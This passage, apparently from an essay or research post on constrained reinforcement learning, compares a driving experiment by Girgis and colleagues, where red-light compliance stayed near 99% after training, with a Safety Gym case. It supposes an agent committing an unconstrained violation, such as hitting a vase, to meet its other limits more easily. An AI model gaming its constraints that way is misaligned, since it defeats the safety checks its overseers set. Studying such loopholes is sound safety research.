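The driving experiment offers a cleaner comparison. Girgis and colleagues set no limit on running red lights because their model almost never did it, but they still measured it. The car obeyed traffic lights in 99.3% of ordinary scenes before reinforcement learning and 99.8% afterwards, so limiting other violations didn't make it run more red lights. But running a red light does little to help a car stay on the road. A harder test would set no limit on a violation that makes the other limits easier to meet, as hitting the vase does for a Safety Gym robot trying to avoid a danger area.
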